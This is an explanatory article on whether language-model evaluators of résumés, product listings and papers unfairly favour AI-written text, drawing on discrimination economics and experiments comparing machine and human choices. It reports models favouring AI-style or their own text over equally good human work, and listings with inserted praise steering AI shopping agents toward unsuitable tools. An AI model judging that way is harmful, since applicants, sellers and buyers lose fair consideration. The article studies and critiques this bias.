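# When a machine evaluator's preference for AI-style text counts as unfair bias

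## What is being judged when a machine judges text

Employers, shoppers and scientific journals have begun to use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to help decide which applicant, product or paper is better. A machine evaluator is a language model that scores, ranks or chooses between texts, or between the things the texts describe. It is also an AI gatekeeper if its judgment decides or influences who gets a job, a sale, a grade or a publication.

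Applicants and sellers write with language models too, so a machine evaluator often reads text that a machine wrote, and in several experiments models chose such text more often than human judges did. Whether that is unfair depends on what the evaluator had to judge and on why it chose as it did. ("Preference", in this literature, means a pattern of choices. It implies nothing about whether a model feels anything.)

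### How a model evaluates text

To have a large language model (LLM) judge a text, someone writes an instruction, called a prompt, pastes in the text and reads the model's answer. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge". *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists three forms of it: judging one text at a time, choosing between two, and ranking a longer list. Nearly all the evidence on AI-style text, meaning text with the typical wording and polish of language-model output, comes from the first two.

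A typical scoring prompt, used in *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a test of models that judge answers about images, requires the model to write detailed feedback and then give a whole number from 1 to 10. Users often add a rubric, a list of criteria such as accuracy, relevance and clarity, which *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes as a way to make verdicts more consistent. Scores can also be used to make comparisons. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), Chen and Xiao had models score each résumé separately against a rubric for the occupation. They then compared two candidates by checking which had the higher score, and ties were possible.

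A prompt that asks a model to choose between texts can be very blunt. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang told the model that it was a résumé screener, showed it two texts marked A and B, and asked which was stronger. They allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had the model act as a shopping adviser whose client wanted a decision. It had to pick one product "even if the product being described is more or less functionally identical" in both descriptions.

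A forced choice like this doesn't allow ties, so a very slight but consistent lean can produce a lopsided tally over hundreds of pairs. A model that chose one kind of text 80% of the time may have only a slight preference for it. The order of the texts also matters. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose between software tools based on their listings. When the two listings were identical, the first one's share of picks was about 72 percentage points higher than the second's. Experimenters therefore either run every pair in both orders, as Laurito and colleagues did, or randomise the order, as Xu and colleagues did.

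According to *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the usual way to check a machine evaluator is to measure how well it agrees with human annotators. This standard is reasonable where people are good judges of what is being evaluated, but weaker where the polish that sways the machine might sway them too.

### Where this happens

Hiring is the best-documented use. SHRM, an American HR association, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025. Of these, 39% reported AI somewhere in their HR work and 27% reported it in recruiting, where extracting information from résumés was one of the routine tasks. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) repeats a much higher figure, that roughly 90% of employers use AI tools to filter and rank candidates, but qualifies it with "allegedly".

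Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its *Key findings* reports that employers mostly used automated tools early on, before any direct human contact, to score and rank CVs, written applications and answers to interview questions. One company in its examples receives around 10,000 applications for 100 roles, which helps explain the appeal. The tools include games and psychometric tests as well as language models, so the findings are only partly about machine evaluators of text. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many of the employers who automate recruitment probably rely on decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and the regulator suspects that some of them wrongly think their tools only support decisions.

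In shopping, the machine more often advises than decides. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) cites an estimate that roughly 23% of consumers made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) reports early Adobe data showing that, by Thanksgiving 2026, visits to retail sites from AI services were up more than 150% from a year earlier. Assistants that can complete a purchase on their own are now widely available, but an analyst told Marketplace that most shoppers still use AI to find products and then click "buy" themselves. The assistant can still act as a gatekeeper, because a shopper is unlikely to buy a product it never mentions.

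There is less evidence on grading and peer review. Xu and colleagues note that journals and conferences are beginning to experiment with language models in peer review, and that similar patterns are emerging in education.

### Presentation quality and underlying quality

Presentation quality is how clearly and well a text conveys its content. Underlying quality is how good the person or thing described is, apart from the text. The two can differ, as when a dull summary describes an excellent nurse.

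The terms vary from paper to paper. Xu and colleagues use "content quality" to mean presentation quality: the clarity, coherence, fluency and organisation with which a résumé communicates the same facts about the same candidate. So when they write that they controlled for content quality, they mean the quality of the writing. They dealt with the candidate's merit separately, by having both texts in each pair describe the same person.

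Chen and Xiao's experiment separates quality from presentation. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations, some qualified, some borderline and some underqualified, and described each one in five ways: as bullet points, with padding, as paragraphs, with AI polish, and with the garbling that software introduces when it extracts text from a document. An automatic check removed versions that changed the evidence. In pairs where one candidate was stronger by design, the best of the small open models they tested scored that candidate higher 78% of the time. When only the presentation changed, the same model reversed about 30% of its decisions, and across the main results the rate ran from roughly 29% to 46%. A reversal may correct an earlier mistake, and the rates don't show which style the models favor. Together, the results show that a model can track underlying quality fairly well and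 still respond a good deal to presentation.

How much presentation *should* count depends on how the text relates to the thing under judgement. Three cases cover most of the ground.

The judges of a writing prize assess the text itself. A short story doesn't stand in for something else whose quality they need to judge, so rewarding good prose is their job. The organisers may require that a person wrote the entry, but that rule is about who may enter and doesn't affect how good the story is.

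A résumé summary, the short paragraph at the top of a résumé, describes the applicant's career and also shows how the applicant writes, organises and chooses what to mention. This sample of their work is very relevant for a copywriter but almost irrelevant for a chef. If a model wrote the summary, it instead shows how well the model writes, and perhaps something about the applicant's skill in using it.

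One example that Xu and colleagues print shows that two summaries of the same job candidate can contain different information. The human-written summary is about a "friendly and outgoing attitude" and a knack for solving network problems. The version by GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model that had read the rest of the same résumé, mentions a university degree, fluency in English and Twi, and experience in education and healthcare. The evaluator saw only the two summaries, and the GPT-4-turbo version contains more of what an employer would want to know.

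A product listing only describes a product, so better wording doesn't make the product itself any better. Wang found that adding several kinds of uncheckable praise, such as "world-class", to a tool's listing raised its share of picks by about 43 percentage points in both of the small models. When the praised tool's numeric limit was too low for the job, for example a 5 MB cap when the user had a 300 MB file, praise raised one model's picks of the useless tool from 16% to 51%. Neither model made this error when the tool covered the wrong region or language, so they took account of some kinds of facts in the listing. A seller may not even need to change the description, since *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing only an item's title could raise its exposure in recommendation systems based on language models.

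Real tasks often mix these cases. A teacher may grade an essay as a piece of writing or as a sample of what the student can do, and the grade means something different in each case. A scientific abstract mainly describes research, but Laurito and colleagues point out that its style may also be a sample of the paper's style. They see more room for legitimate inference from style in an abstract than in a product advertisement, and that seems right.

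### Preferences for a style, an author and a label

The phrase "models prefer AI text" can refer to any of three preferences.

One possibility is that the evaluator prefers AI-style text, whoever submitted it. This preference would benefit a person who naturally writes in that smooth, even style, but might not benefit someone who used a model and then roughened up the result. AI–AI bias occurs when a machine evaluator favours things described in text written by any language model, beyond what quality explains.

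Self-preference is the narrower tendency of a model to favour text it wrote itself. Detecting it requires comparing the model's text with text from another model. Comparing it with human writing is not enough, because the model's text is also AI-style text, and a preference for that style would produce the same choices. Xu and colleagues run both comparisons and call both "self-preference", so readers need to check which one a given number comes from. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) cites a finding that falls between the two, that models favour output from their own model family, meaning closely related models from the same developer.

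A model's preference for its own text is easy to confuse with a preference for text by language models in general. The 2024 version of the study by Laurito and colleagues had a subtitle about models favouring "their own generated content". In the journal version, *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), this became communications "generated by large language models". The later wording fits the experiment better, since the models often judged text that other models had written.

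The remaining preference is for text *labelled* as AI-written, which an experimenter can test by attaching different author labels to the same text. Laurito and colleagues used no labels. They studied only the effect of the style that goes with each kind of author, without assuming that the models recognised who had written what. Their results therefore do not show how a model would respond if told that a machine wrote the text. It could favour AI style but still mark down text labelled as AI-written.

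### One choice, four explanations

Suppose that two people apply for a customer-service job and would be equally good at it. Applicant A wrote the résumé summary unaided, and applicant B had a language model write it. The machine evaluator answers "B". At least four things could lie behind that letter:

- **Better writing.** B's summary gets the relevant experience across more clearly, and the evaluator responds to that.
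- **A sound inference.** Applicants who send in such text really are better at the job on average, perhaps because they take more care, and the evaluator treats the style as evidence of this. Here the inference misfires, because A and B are equally good, but it holds for applicants in general.
- **A false inference.** The evaluator treats the style as evidence in just the same way, but applicants who use it are no better than the rest.
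- **A liking unrelated to the task.** The evaluator picks AI-style text regardless of what the style indicates about the applicant.

Laurito and colleagues make much the same distinction between a defective inference and what they call a "brute" preference that has nothing to do with the task, and they grant that prose style might be some indication of quality. They think the most likely explanation in some cases is a kind of halo effect, in which reading model-written prose arbitrarily makes a model more favorable towards whatever the prose describes. Economists who study discrimination similarly distinguish between preferences, accurate beliefs and mistaken beliefs.

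The evaluator answers "B" in all four situations, so the answer alone does not show why it was chosen. Collecting more pairs of the same kind does not help much, because a tally of 80 choices out of 100 measures the strength of the tendency but not its cause. Asking the model for its reasons may not settle the question either, because it could write that B's summary is "clearer and more professional" in every case, whether or not that produced the choice. Several of the explanations can also be true at once, in any proportion.

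Which of them is at work matters more in some cases than in others. In the writing prize, better writing fully justifies the preference, and the judge has nothing beyond the text to make inferences about. With the kettle, better writing justifies very little. A clear listing helps a buyer check the facts, but once the facts are clear, further polish is no reason to buy. The résumé summary is a harder case than either, because the writing is some evidence about the applicant, and how much depends on the job and on who wrote it.

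## Preference, accurate belief and mistaken belief in economic theory

Economists have argued since the 1950s about why employers sometimes pay two equally productive workers differently. The case of the two customer-service applicants raises a similar problem, because the decision is visible but could have several causes. The models that economists built to distinguish these causes apply fairly well to machine evaluators, although the idea of a "taste" needs some care.

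### Becker's taste for discrimination

Economists used to assume that employers care only about workers' productivity. Gary Becker dropped this assumption in his 1957 book *The Economics of Discrimination*. He gave each employer a "discrimination coefficient", which counts dislike of a group as an extra cost of hiring its members. An employer with a coefficient of 0.1 treats a $20 hourly wage for a member of the disliked group as if it were $22. If other workers of the same ability cost $20 an hour, this employer will hire from the disliked group only at about $18.18 or less. The book also covers workers and customers who discriminate. Becker's Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992), gives the examples of employees who refuse to work under a woman and a customer who avoids a Black car salesman.

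Taste-based discrimination means treating equally good candidates differently because of a preference about the group itself. Becker's employer may know that both workers would do the job equally well. Becker's 1960s encyclopedia article *Discrimination, Economic* measures prejudice by how much money or other resources a person will give up to indulge it. This measure, the discrimination coefficient, can also be negative, in which case the employer will pay extra to hire members of the group. Only the difference in preference between groups affects a choice, so a liking for AI-style text and a dislike of all other text would lead to the same decisions.

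### Inferring quality from a group

Edmund Phelps showed in 1972 that an employer with no such taste might still treat equals unequally. Phelps's employer wants productive workers but cannot observe productivity directly. The employer sees a test result, which is informative but noisy, and the worker's group. Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, gives the employer's best estimate as a weighted average:

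estimated productivity = r × (test result) + (1 − r) × (average productivity of the group)

The weight r is the variance of productivity within the group divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the test's noise. The more reliable the test, the closer r is to 1. Suppose two workers both score 80, r is 0.6, and their groups average 70 and 60. The employer then estimates their productivity at 76 and 72. The employer moves each score towards the group's average for the same reason that a student who does brilliantly in one exam will probably do a little less well in the next.

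An employer who uses group membership as evidence of quality, and is right about the group averages, is engaging in accurate statistical discrimination. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) note in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* that economists sometimes call this "efficient discrimination" because it makes the best use of limited information. Whether it is also fair is a moral question that the model doesn't settle.

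The test can also reveal more about one group than another. AI-style summaries, for example, might reveal less about applicants than other summaries do, because language models make the work of good and bad writers more alike. Suppose r is 0.5 for AI-style summaries and 0.7 for the rest, and average quality is 60 in both groups. When both summaries look like an 80, the estimates are 70 for the AI-style applicant and 74 for the other. When both look like a 40, the estimates are 50 and 46. An evaluator with no preference for either style, and no belief that either group is better on average, would therefore favour the AI-style applicant when both summaries look weak and the other applicant when both look strong.

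Who loses from this depends on how selective the gatekeeper is. Bohren and colleagues call a market "cherry-picking" if the evaluator would reject a worker when it knew only the worker's group, and "lemon-dropping" if it would hire that worker. A company with 10,000 applications for 100 roles is cherry-picking, which puts the group whose texts reveal less at a disadvantage.

Phelps took the group averages as given. Kenneth Arrow argued in *The Theory of Discrimination* (a 1971 working paper, published in 1973) that employers' beliefs can help create those averages. Onuchic explains the mechanism using a model that Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury published in 1993. All workers start out unskilled and can become skilled at a cost that varies from person to person but is distributed the same way in both groups. Firms see only a worker's group and a noisy sign of skill. If they expect few members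 of a group to be skilled, they give less credit to a good sign from that group. Its members then gain less from becoming skilled, so fewer do it, and the firms' expectation turns out to be correct. A more optimistic expectation could also have turned out to be correct, and would have left both firms and workers better off.

People can adopt AI-style text at will, unlike race or sex, and this creates another way for a false belief to come true. Suppose screening models favour AI-style text for no good reason. Conscientious applicants find out and start using a language model, while careless ones don't bother. Eventually AI-style text does indicate a more conscientious applicant, and a belief that was false when the screening began has become accurate. A researcher who measured the averages only at the end would see nothing wrong with the inference.

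### When the belief is false

In the standard models, employers know the true averages, but Bohren and colleagues (2025) argue that real employers often don't. They reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination published in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018. About 62% discussed whether discrimination came from taste or from statistical inference, but fewer than 7% tested whether the beliefs behind the inference were accurate.

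Mistaken statistical discrimination, which Bohren and colleagues call "inaccurate", is the same inference made from false beliefs about the group averages. Such beliefs can come from stereotypes that exaggerate a real difference or from missing information. For example, an employer may be right about how two groups compare in the general population but wrong about how their applicants compare, because unusually able members of one group tend to apply.

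In a hiring experiment, Bohren and colleagues had 589 people in the United States and India take a 50-question maths quiz. Another 577 people played employers. Each employer read 20 short profiles, which listed things like a worker's age, gender, country and favourite film, and stated the most they would pay to hire each worker. A hired worker earned the employer one cent per correct answer, so a profit-seeking employer should offer at most one cent for each answer they expected the worker to get right.

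The employers offered Indian workers 2.14 cents more on average than American workers, although the Americans in these profiles had scored 0.65 points higher. A researcher who assumed that the employers knew this would have to conclude that they had a taste for hiring Indian workers. But when the experimenters asked the employers to guess the average scores, they guessed that Indian workers had scored 2.72 points higher. This false belief was large enough to explain the whole pay gap. If anything, the employers offered Indian workers slightly less than their own beliefs implied.

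The researchers then told the employers the true averages and had them evaluate ten more workers each. The gap between the two countries halved, to 1.07 cents. But the gap between men and women grew by 0.64 cents, because the employers had underestimated how far the men's average exceeded the women's. Correcting a false belief can therefore increase unequal treatment. The experiment had no comparison group that stated its beliefs without learning the averages, so other causes, such as a wish to please the experimenters, may explain part of the change.

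### A formula for text evaluation

Becker's taste and Phelps's estimate fit into one equation. Suppose that a machine evaluator gives texts scores out of 100, and let s be how good the candidate looks from the text alone. Following Phelps, the evaluator combines s with the average quality that it attributes to submissions in that style. It then adds a taste of t points if the text is AI-style. (Bohren and colleagues represent taste as a different hiring threshold for each group. Lowering the threshold by t points has the same effect as adding t points to the score.) The scores are:

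AI-style text: r × s + (1 − r) × (believed average for AI-style submissions) + t

other text: r × s + (1 − r) × (believed average for other submissions)

If the two texts look equally good, s is the same in both lines and drops out when one score is subtracted from the other:

score gap = t + (1 − r) × (believed difference in average quality)

"Belief" here means the number that would explain the evaluator's scores. Like "preference", the term implies nothing about what goes on in a model's mind. The believed difference equals the true difference plus an error, so the gap consists of a taste, an accurate belief and a mistake.

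Suppose t is 3 and r is 0.6. Suppose also that AI-style submissions are 2 points better on average, but the evaluator believes they are 10 points better. Belief then contributes (1 − r) × 10 = 0.4 × 10 = 4 points, and the score gap is 7 points. Taste accounts for 3 of these, accurate belief for 0.8 (0.4 × 2) and error for 3.2 (0.4 × 8). Only the 0.8 points from accurate belief help the evaluator choose better candidates.

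Each extra point of apparent quality raises the score by only 0.6 points, so the other text has to look about 11.7 points better to make up a gap of 7 points in the score.

The formula uses the same r for both styles. It also assumes that the evaluator reads each text without distortion, which may well be wrong for AI-style text. In a footnote, Bohren and colleagues mention an evaluator who believes that one group's results are all inflated by a fixed amount and subtracts that amount. Polished prose could make a candidate look better than they are, and a model might subtract too little. The halo effect that Laurito and colleagues suspect could work this way. If the inflation is 5 points and the evaluator corrects for none of it, the AI-style candidate gains another 3 points when r is 0.6 and 4.5 points when r is 0.9. The effect of this error grows as the evaluator relies more on the text,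 while the effect of a mistaken belief about averages shrinks.

### Why matched pairs cannot tell taste from belief

A correspondence experiment sends evaluators matched applications that differ in one feature and compares the responses. Many studies of AI-style text work like this, with two texts about the same product or candidate. Such an experiment can detect the gap of 7 points, but many combinations of taste and belief would produce it. Bohren and colleagues prove that for any evaluator who discriminates, there could be another who acts purely from taste, and another who acts purely from belief, and all of them would make the same decisions. They call the full set of such combinations an "isodiscrimination curve". In the example, it contains every evaluator for whom t plus 0.4 times the believed difference equals 7. Here are four of them, with the gap that each would show if r rose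 to 0.9:

| Taste | Believed difference | Score gap when r = 0.6 | Score gap when r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 0 | 17.5 | 7 | 1.75 |
| 10 | −7.5 | 7 | 9.25 |

The evaluator in the bottom row believes that AI-style submissions are worse on average and favours them anyway.

When an experimenter pairs two descriptions of the same kettle, the true difference in quality is zero, but the evaluator may still believe there is one. It doesn't know how the experimenter made the pair, so it may treat style as a sign of quality even though style reveals nothing about quality here. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, in which clear and careful descriptions may often have gone with better products and better applicants. A model could apply this pattern to a pair for which it doesn't hold.

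Telling the model that the two products are identical would help. Laurito and colleagues mentioned this possibility in their product prompt, but only to make the model choose even in that case.

Inferring quality from style is always wrong within such an experiment, because the experimenter designed it that way. Among real applicants, the correlation between style and quality might hold, might have held only in the past, or might never have held. Laurito and colleagues presume that treating signs of machine authorship as evidence of quality is a defective inference, but they call this presumption "defeasible", meaning that further evidence could overturn it. That evidence has to come from outside the experiment, because their matched pairs can't supply it. Outcome tests use data on how accepted candidates later perform, but even these data cannot distinguish taste from false belief without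 further information.

### What better information does to the gap

The last column of the table suggests testing the evaluator with better evidence about the individual candidate, so that r rises from 0.6 to 0.9. For the evaluator with a taste of 3 and a believed difference of 10, the accurate part of the belief then adds 0.2 to the score gap instead of 0.8, and the error adds 0.8 instead of 3.2. The taste still adds 3, so the gap falls from 7 to 4. With perfect evidence it would fall to 3, which is the taste alone.

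Raising r that far takes a lot of evidence. If one sample of a candidate's work gives an r of 0.6, two equally informative samples give 0.75 and six give 0.9.

Bohren and colleagues show that an experimenter can find the taste without knowing r or what the evaluator believes, by measuring how the evaluator treats each group with two different amounts of evidence. In the example, the other text has to look 11.7 points better to be treated equally when there is one sample, and 7.3 points better when there are two. In their model, this lead is the taste plus an amount that halves whenever the number of samples doubles. That amount must therefore be about 8.7 points with one sample and 4.3 with two, which leaves a taste of 3.

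Experimenters can learn little about evaluators' beliefs from this method. An evaluator who thinks a group's average is very low can behave exactly like one who thinks the average is only somewhat low but the group's members vary little. To find out whether a belief is accurate, the experimenter also needs data on the true averages.

The extra samples must be the same kind as the first. Bohren and colleagues suggest showing five customer reviews instead of one. Adding an exam score to information about someone's education would not work, because the evaluator may think exam scores are more informative about one group than the other.

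This requirement is awkward to meet for AI-style text. More prose of the same kind also brings more of the style, so the evaluator's taste for it might grow, and any overrating caused by polish would remain. A standard work test avoids the style but is a different kind of evidence. A gap that survives several more paragraphs of model-written text is therefore weak evidence of taste. A gap that survived detailed test results that left little doubt about who was better would be stronger evidence.

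Another approach is to ask the evaluator what it believes. Bohren and colleagues found that even the human employers in the hiring experiment showed only weak correlations (0.10 to 0.15) between their stated beliefs about a group and their wage offers to its members. A language model will estimate the average quality of AI-style submissions when asked, but the estimate may be unrelated to its choices.

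The experimenter can instead tell the evaluator the true averages and see whether its choices change. Bohren and colleagues expect people with honest but mistaken beliefs to adjust, and people who use their beliefs to excuse a dislike not to. The result is harder to interpret with a model, because one whose choices don't change may have a preference or may just be bad at applying statistics from a prompt to a particular case.

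### Whether a model can have a taste

In Becker's theory, a prejudiced employer gives up income to satisfy a taste for discrimination. A language model has no income, and it won't work with the person or use the product it recommends. It has no evident stake in the outcome, so it may seem odd to say that it has a taste at all.

By Becker's definition, a machine evaluator can have a taste for discrimination. Becker defends a "behavioristic" concept of prejudice in his encyclopedia article, judging prejudice by what someone will sacrifice rather than what they feel. A machine evaluator can sacrifice the goal that its user gave it. If its taste is worth 3 points, it will pass over a candidate whom it estimates to be 2 points better. The user bears the loss, but an experimenter can still measure it by steadily improving the disfavoured option until the model switches.

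Laurito and colleagues use the term "brute" preference for a similar idea. They define discrimination narrowly, as a pattern of choices that has consequences and that follows the candidate's identity but nothing else relevant to the choice. This covers both a brute preference and a bad inference, which they regard as two ways for a decision-maker to malfunction. Neither requires hostility towards humans.

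A model's taste is hard to separate from its estimate of quality. A person can admit that one applicant would do the job better and still prefer the other, but a model that replies only "B" gives no separate estimate. Researchers could ask it to predict each candidate's performance before it chooses. If it then chose the candidate it expected to do worse, that would show a taste in Becker's sense. But a liking for the style may already have raised the prediction, in which case it would look like a belief about quality. The taste in the formula is therefore best understood as the part of the gap that remains when the evidence about quality is as good as it can be.

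That remainder may have several causes. Bohren and colleagues point out that employers who pay men and women more equally than their beliefs imply may do so because they fear the law or value equal pay, not necessarily because they dislike men. In the same experiment, employers offered tea drinkers about half a cent more than coffee drinkers, a gap few people would attribute to dislike of coffee drinkers. A model trained to treat certain groups alike might show a similar remainder.

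### Whether competition removes a taste

Becker's theory seems to imply that prejudice should reduce an employer's profits. If prejudiced employers avoid a group, its members' wages fall, and unprejudiced employers can hire equally good workers for less. These employers earn more and expand until the group's wages match its productivity. Onuchic reports that in 1998 Arrow criticized the theory for neglecting what he called Darwinian principles, since competition should leave only unprejudiced employers in business, yet differences in pay persisted. Arrow (1971), in *Some Models of Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market*, had already studied a model that predicted the segregation economists observed, but it also predicted equal wages, which they did not observe.

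Becker did not expect competition to eliminate all discrimination. In an encyclopedia article, Becker conceded that discrimination exists, and sometimes flourishes, in competitive economies. In the Nobel lecture, Becker added that whether unprejudiced employers drive out prejudiced ones depends on how tastes vary among employers and on the technology of production. Becker also thought that workers and customers were far more important sources of discrimination than employers, and saw no reason to expect competition to eliminate their discrimination unless enough efficient firms could serve separate markets.

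Prejudiced employers can also survive competition when looking for a job takes time, as in a 1995 model by Dan Black that Onuchic describes. Suppose that finding an employer willing to make an offer normally costs a worker $100 in time and effort. If half of all employers refuse to hire the worker's group, it costs $200 on average. The worker then has more to lose by turning down an offer and will accept less, so even unprejudiced employers can offer lower wages and still fill their jobs. Prejudiced firms face less pressure from rivals as a result and may stay in business. Laurito and colleagues rely on models like this to argue that bias against human writers could persist in a real market.

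An employer whose screening model favors AI-style text has an even stronger reason to change than Becker's prejudiced employer, because it gets worse staff without the satisfaction that Becker's employer pays for. But it must first discover the problem, and it never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed. Bohren and colleagues note that false beliefs can last indefinitely where decision-makers get little or no feedback. If many firms also rent the same few models, there may be no unbiased competitor to take advantage of the mistake.

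The argument is even weaker when the job has a fixed salary. Becker observes in his encyclopedia article that if equal-pay laws or other rules keep a group's wages from falling, employers lose nothing by refusing to hire its members. An applicant who writes without a model doesn't usually offer to work for less. When far more people could do the job well than the company needs, it can choose among them by prose style and lose nothing, although the applicants may lose a lot. The same is true of a scientific journal with more good papers than space, since authors can't win a place by lowering a price.

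In shopping, competition could even make the problem worse. An assistant that recommends products acts for the customer, so its taste for AI-style text works like customer discrimination, which Becker did not expect competition to remove. A seller who keeps a plain, human-written listing loses sales to one who has a model rewrite it, so competition pushes sellers towards AI-style text without removing the assistants' taste for it.

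## Experiments that compare machine choices with human choices

Matched pairs can show that an evaluator treats AI-style text differently, but not why. Laurito and colleagues tried to find out why by giving the same pairs to people. If people chose the model-written descriptions as often as machines did, those descriptions might be better. If machines chose them much more often, that would need another explanation. The study appeared in PNAS in July 2025 and has since drawn a critical letter, a reply and a reanalysis of its data.

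### Products, papers and films

The experiments covered 109 products from a shopping site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. A person had already described each one in a product listing, an abstract or a Wikipedia plot summary. Five language models then wrote competing descriptions: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the downloadable models Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. The same five models also chose between the human and machine descriptions. All five date from 2024 or earlier, so their percentages may not hold for current models.

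The writing models had much more information about some items than others. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the seller's listing to a list of features, and the writing model received that list and the product's title. For papers, it received the whole text without the abstract. For films, it received only the title and year, so it had to rely on what it had learned about the film in training. Laurito and colleagues describe the paired texts as equivalent in content. That description fits the products fairly well, but the two summaries of a film could easily cover different parts of the plot.

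In the 2024 draft by Laurito and colleagues, the prompt for products asked for an advertising description and added "Make it attractive to buyers". The resulting descriptions tended to overstate the product's merits compared with the sellers' own listings, so the researchers also tried a plainer prompt that asked only for a product listing. Models still favoured the model-written text. For papers, the prompt included a note about length, because otherwise the models wrote abstracts two to three times as long as the human ones.

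In separate prompts, the researchers asked the model to recommend a product to a client, to say which of two papers would be more appropriate for a literature review with room for only one, and to say which film it would recommend for purchase. The model answered in its own words, and the researchers used a second query to extract its choice. They left out answers with no clear choice.

The experiments presented each pair in both orders because position strongly affected some models' choices. Llama picked the first product 73% of the time, and GPT-4 did the same with films. Qwen picked the first paper only 40% of the time. Swapping the order stops position from favouring either author, but it also hides part of a model's preference for model-written text. Suppose a model picks the first item in 80% of cases regardless of content, and picks the model-written one in 90% of the rest. Its overall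 rate of picking model-written text is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%, which looks like near-indifference.

The table gives the share of choices that went to the item with the model-written description. The figures for models are averages over the evaluators.

| Items | GPT-4 text: people | GPT-4 text: models | GPT-3.5 text: people | GPT-3.5 text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
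| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

People and models differed most on products. People preferred the sellers' listings, while models preferred the model-written ones, with gaps of 53 and 37 percentage points between people and models. For papers and films, people also leaned towards GPT-4's text, but less than the models did. There was no gap between people and models for GPT-3.5's film summaries.

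### What 13 research assistants can establish

The human choices in the table came from 13 research assistants of varied backgrounds, recruited through an online job board. Six worked on each dataset. They saw the pairs in random order and without authors' names. Laurito and colleagues call this part of the study preliminary, and it has several weaknesses that affect the smaller gaps more than the large ones.

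Unlike the models, the assistants could answer "no preference". In the 2024 draft's raw counts for GPT-3.5's product listings, the assistants chose the model's text 94 times, the seller's text 185 times and neither 42 times. They therefore chose the model's text in 29% of all answers, the figure given in the published table, and in 34% of the answers that stated a preference. The 34% figure is the fairer comparison with the models, because the researchers dropped the models' unclear answers.

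The draft has between 214 and 322 answers for each type of text, but they came from six people, and one person's answers tend to reflect the same tastes. If the six individual rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for their average extends about 16 points in either direction, however many pairs each person judges. The gaps for products are far larger than that, but most of the gaps for papers and films, which range from −1 to 17 points, are smaller.

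People may also be less consistent than models, and this alone can create a gap between their rates. Suppose that two judges both prefer AI-style text by an average of one point, but each judgment also contains a random error. A judge whose errors have a standard deviation of 1.3 points picks the AI-style text 78% of the time, while one whose errors have a standard deviation of 3.6 points picks it 61% of the time. These match the models' and people's rates for GPT-4's abstracts. A similar difference in consistency would account for the rates of 70% and 58% for GPT-4's film summaries. It can't account for the product results, because random error moves a rate towards 50% but never past it.

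A small test in *Judging the Judges* (2026) shows how much human readers can disagree about markdown, the formatting that adds headings, bold type and bullet points to plain text. Two readers, one of them the paper's first author, looked at 30 pairs of answers with the same content and chose the version they would rather read. They agreed on 53% of the pairs, about what would be expected by chance. Four of the five machine evaluators chose markdown almost every time, at rates 17 to 40 percentage points above the readers' average. The paper defines bias as "a systematic preference that human readers do not share", and by that definition these four are biased. But the readers hardly had a shared preference to compare them with, and the machines could be choosing markdown so often because they apply a weak preference very consistently.

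### Whether people set an upper limit on quality

Laurito and colleagues treat the human rate as a plausible upper limit on how much of the preference for model-written text reflects genuine signs of quality. They reason that if something about the prose did indicate a better product, people would respond to it too, so any excess in the machines' rate would have to be bias.

This can fail if people miss something the machines pick up. The 2024 draft concedes that models may be "superhuman" shoppers. *DSArena* (2026), which compares data analyses by AI agents, provides recent evidence from another field that people overlook some aspects of quality. Three current models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, agreed with human votes on only about two-thirds of 500 comparisons. The models gave more weight than people did to statistical soundness and less to visual clarity and presentation.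 In one case, the human user preferred a report with better charts. All three models chose the other report, and two explained that it handled incomplete follow-up data properly and didn't mistake a non-significant result for proof of no difference. Treating human preference as the upper limit on quality would have counted the models' preference for better statistics as bias. However, AI agents produced both reports, so the case concerns human judgment in general and not the appeal of AI-style text.

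It is harder to see what shoppers could have missed in the product listings, because the model-written listing took its facts from the seller's and so had little to add. The remaining possibility is that products described in model-style prose are better across the market as a whole. Models would then have to detect this correlation while people missed it and tended to prefer the seller's prose.

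The argument could also fail because people have tastes of their own. If the assistants disliked prose that sounded machine-written, their taste accounts for part of the 53-point gap. Removing the authors' names doesn't rule this out, because some readers can still recognise machine-written text. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) had 19 native speakers with expertise in language technology examine text in nine languages. These experts identified its source with an average accuracy of 87.6%. Their preferences were about evenly split overall, but they strongly tended to favour model-written text when they couldn't tell where it came from. This suggests that recognising machine prose can put people off it. Assistants from a job board were probably worse at recognising it than these experts, but how much worse is unknown.

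People could also share the machines' bias toward AI-written text. Laurito and colleagues mention "AI charisma", an appeal that model-written prose might have for any reader. Using the human rate to measure quality would then count some bias as quality, and the gap between the machine and human rates would understate the machines' bias. Comparing with people can therefore make that bias look too large or too small, so it is better to treat the human benchmark as a point of comparison than as a limit.

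The value of a human comparison also depends on who the people are. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) recruited 28 expert writers and 131 lay readers to compare human and AI prose, because experts don't always represent the people who buy books. The natural comparison is with customers for a shopping assistant and with researchers in the field for a literature review. Laurito and colleagues' study included neither group.

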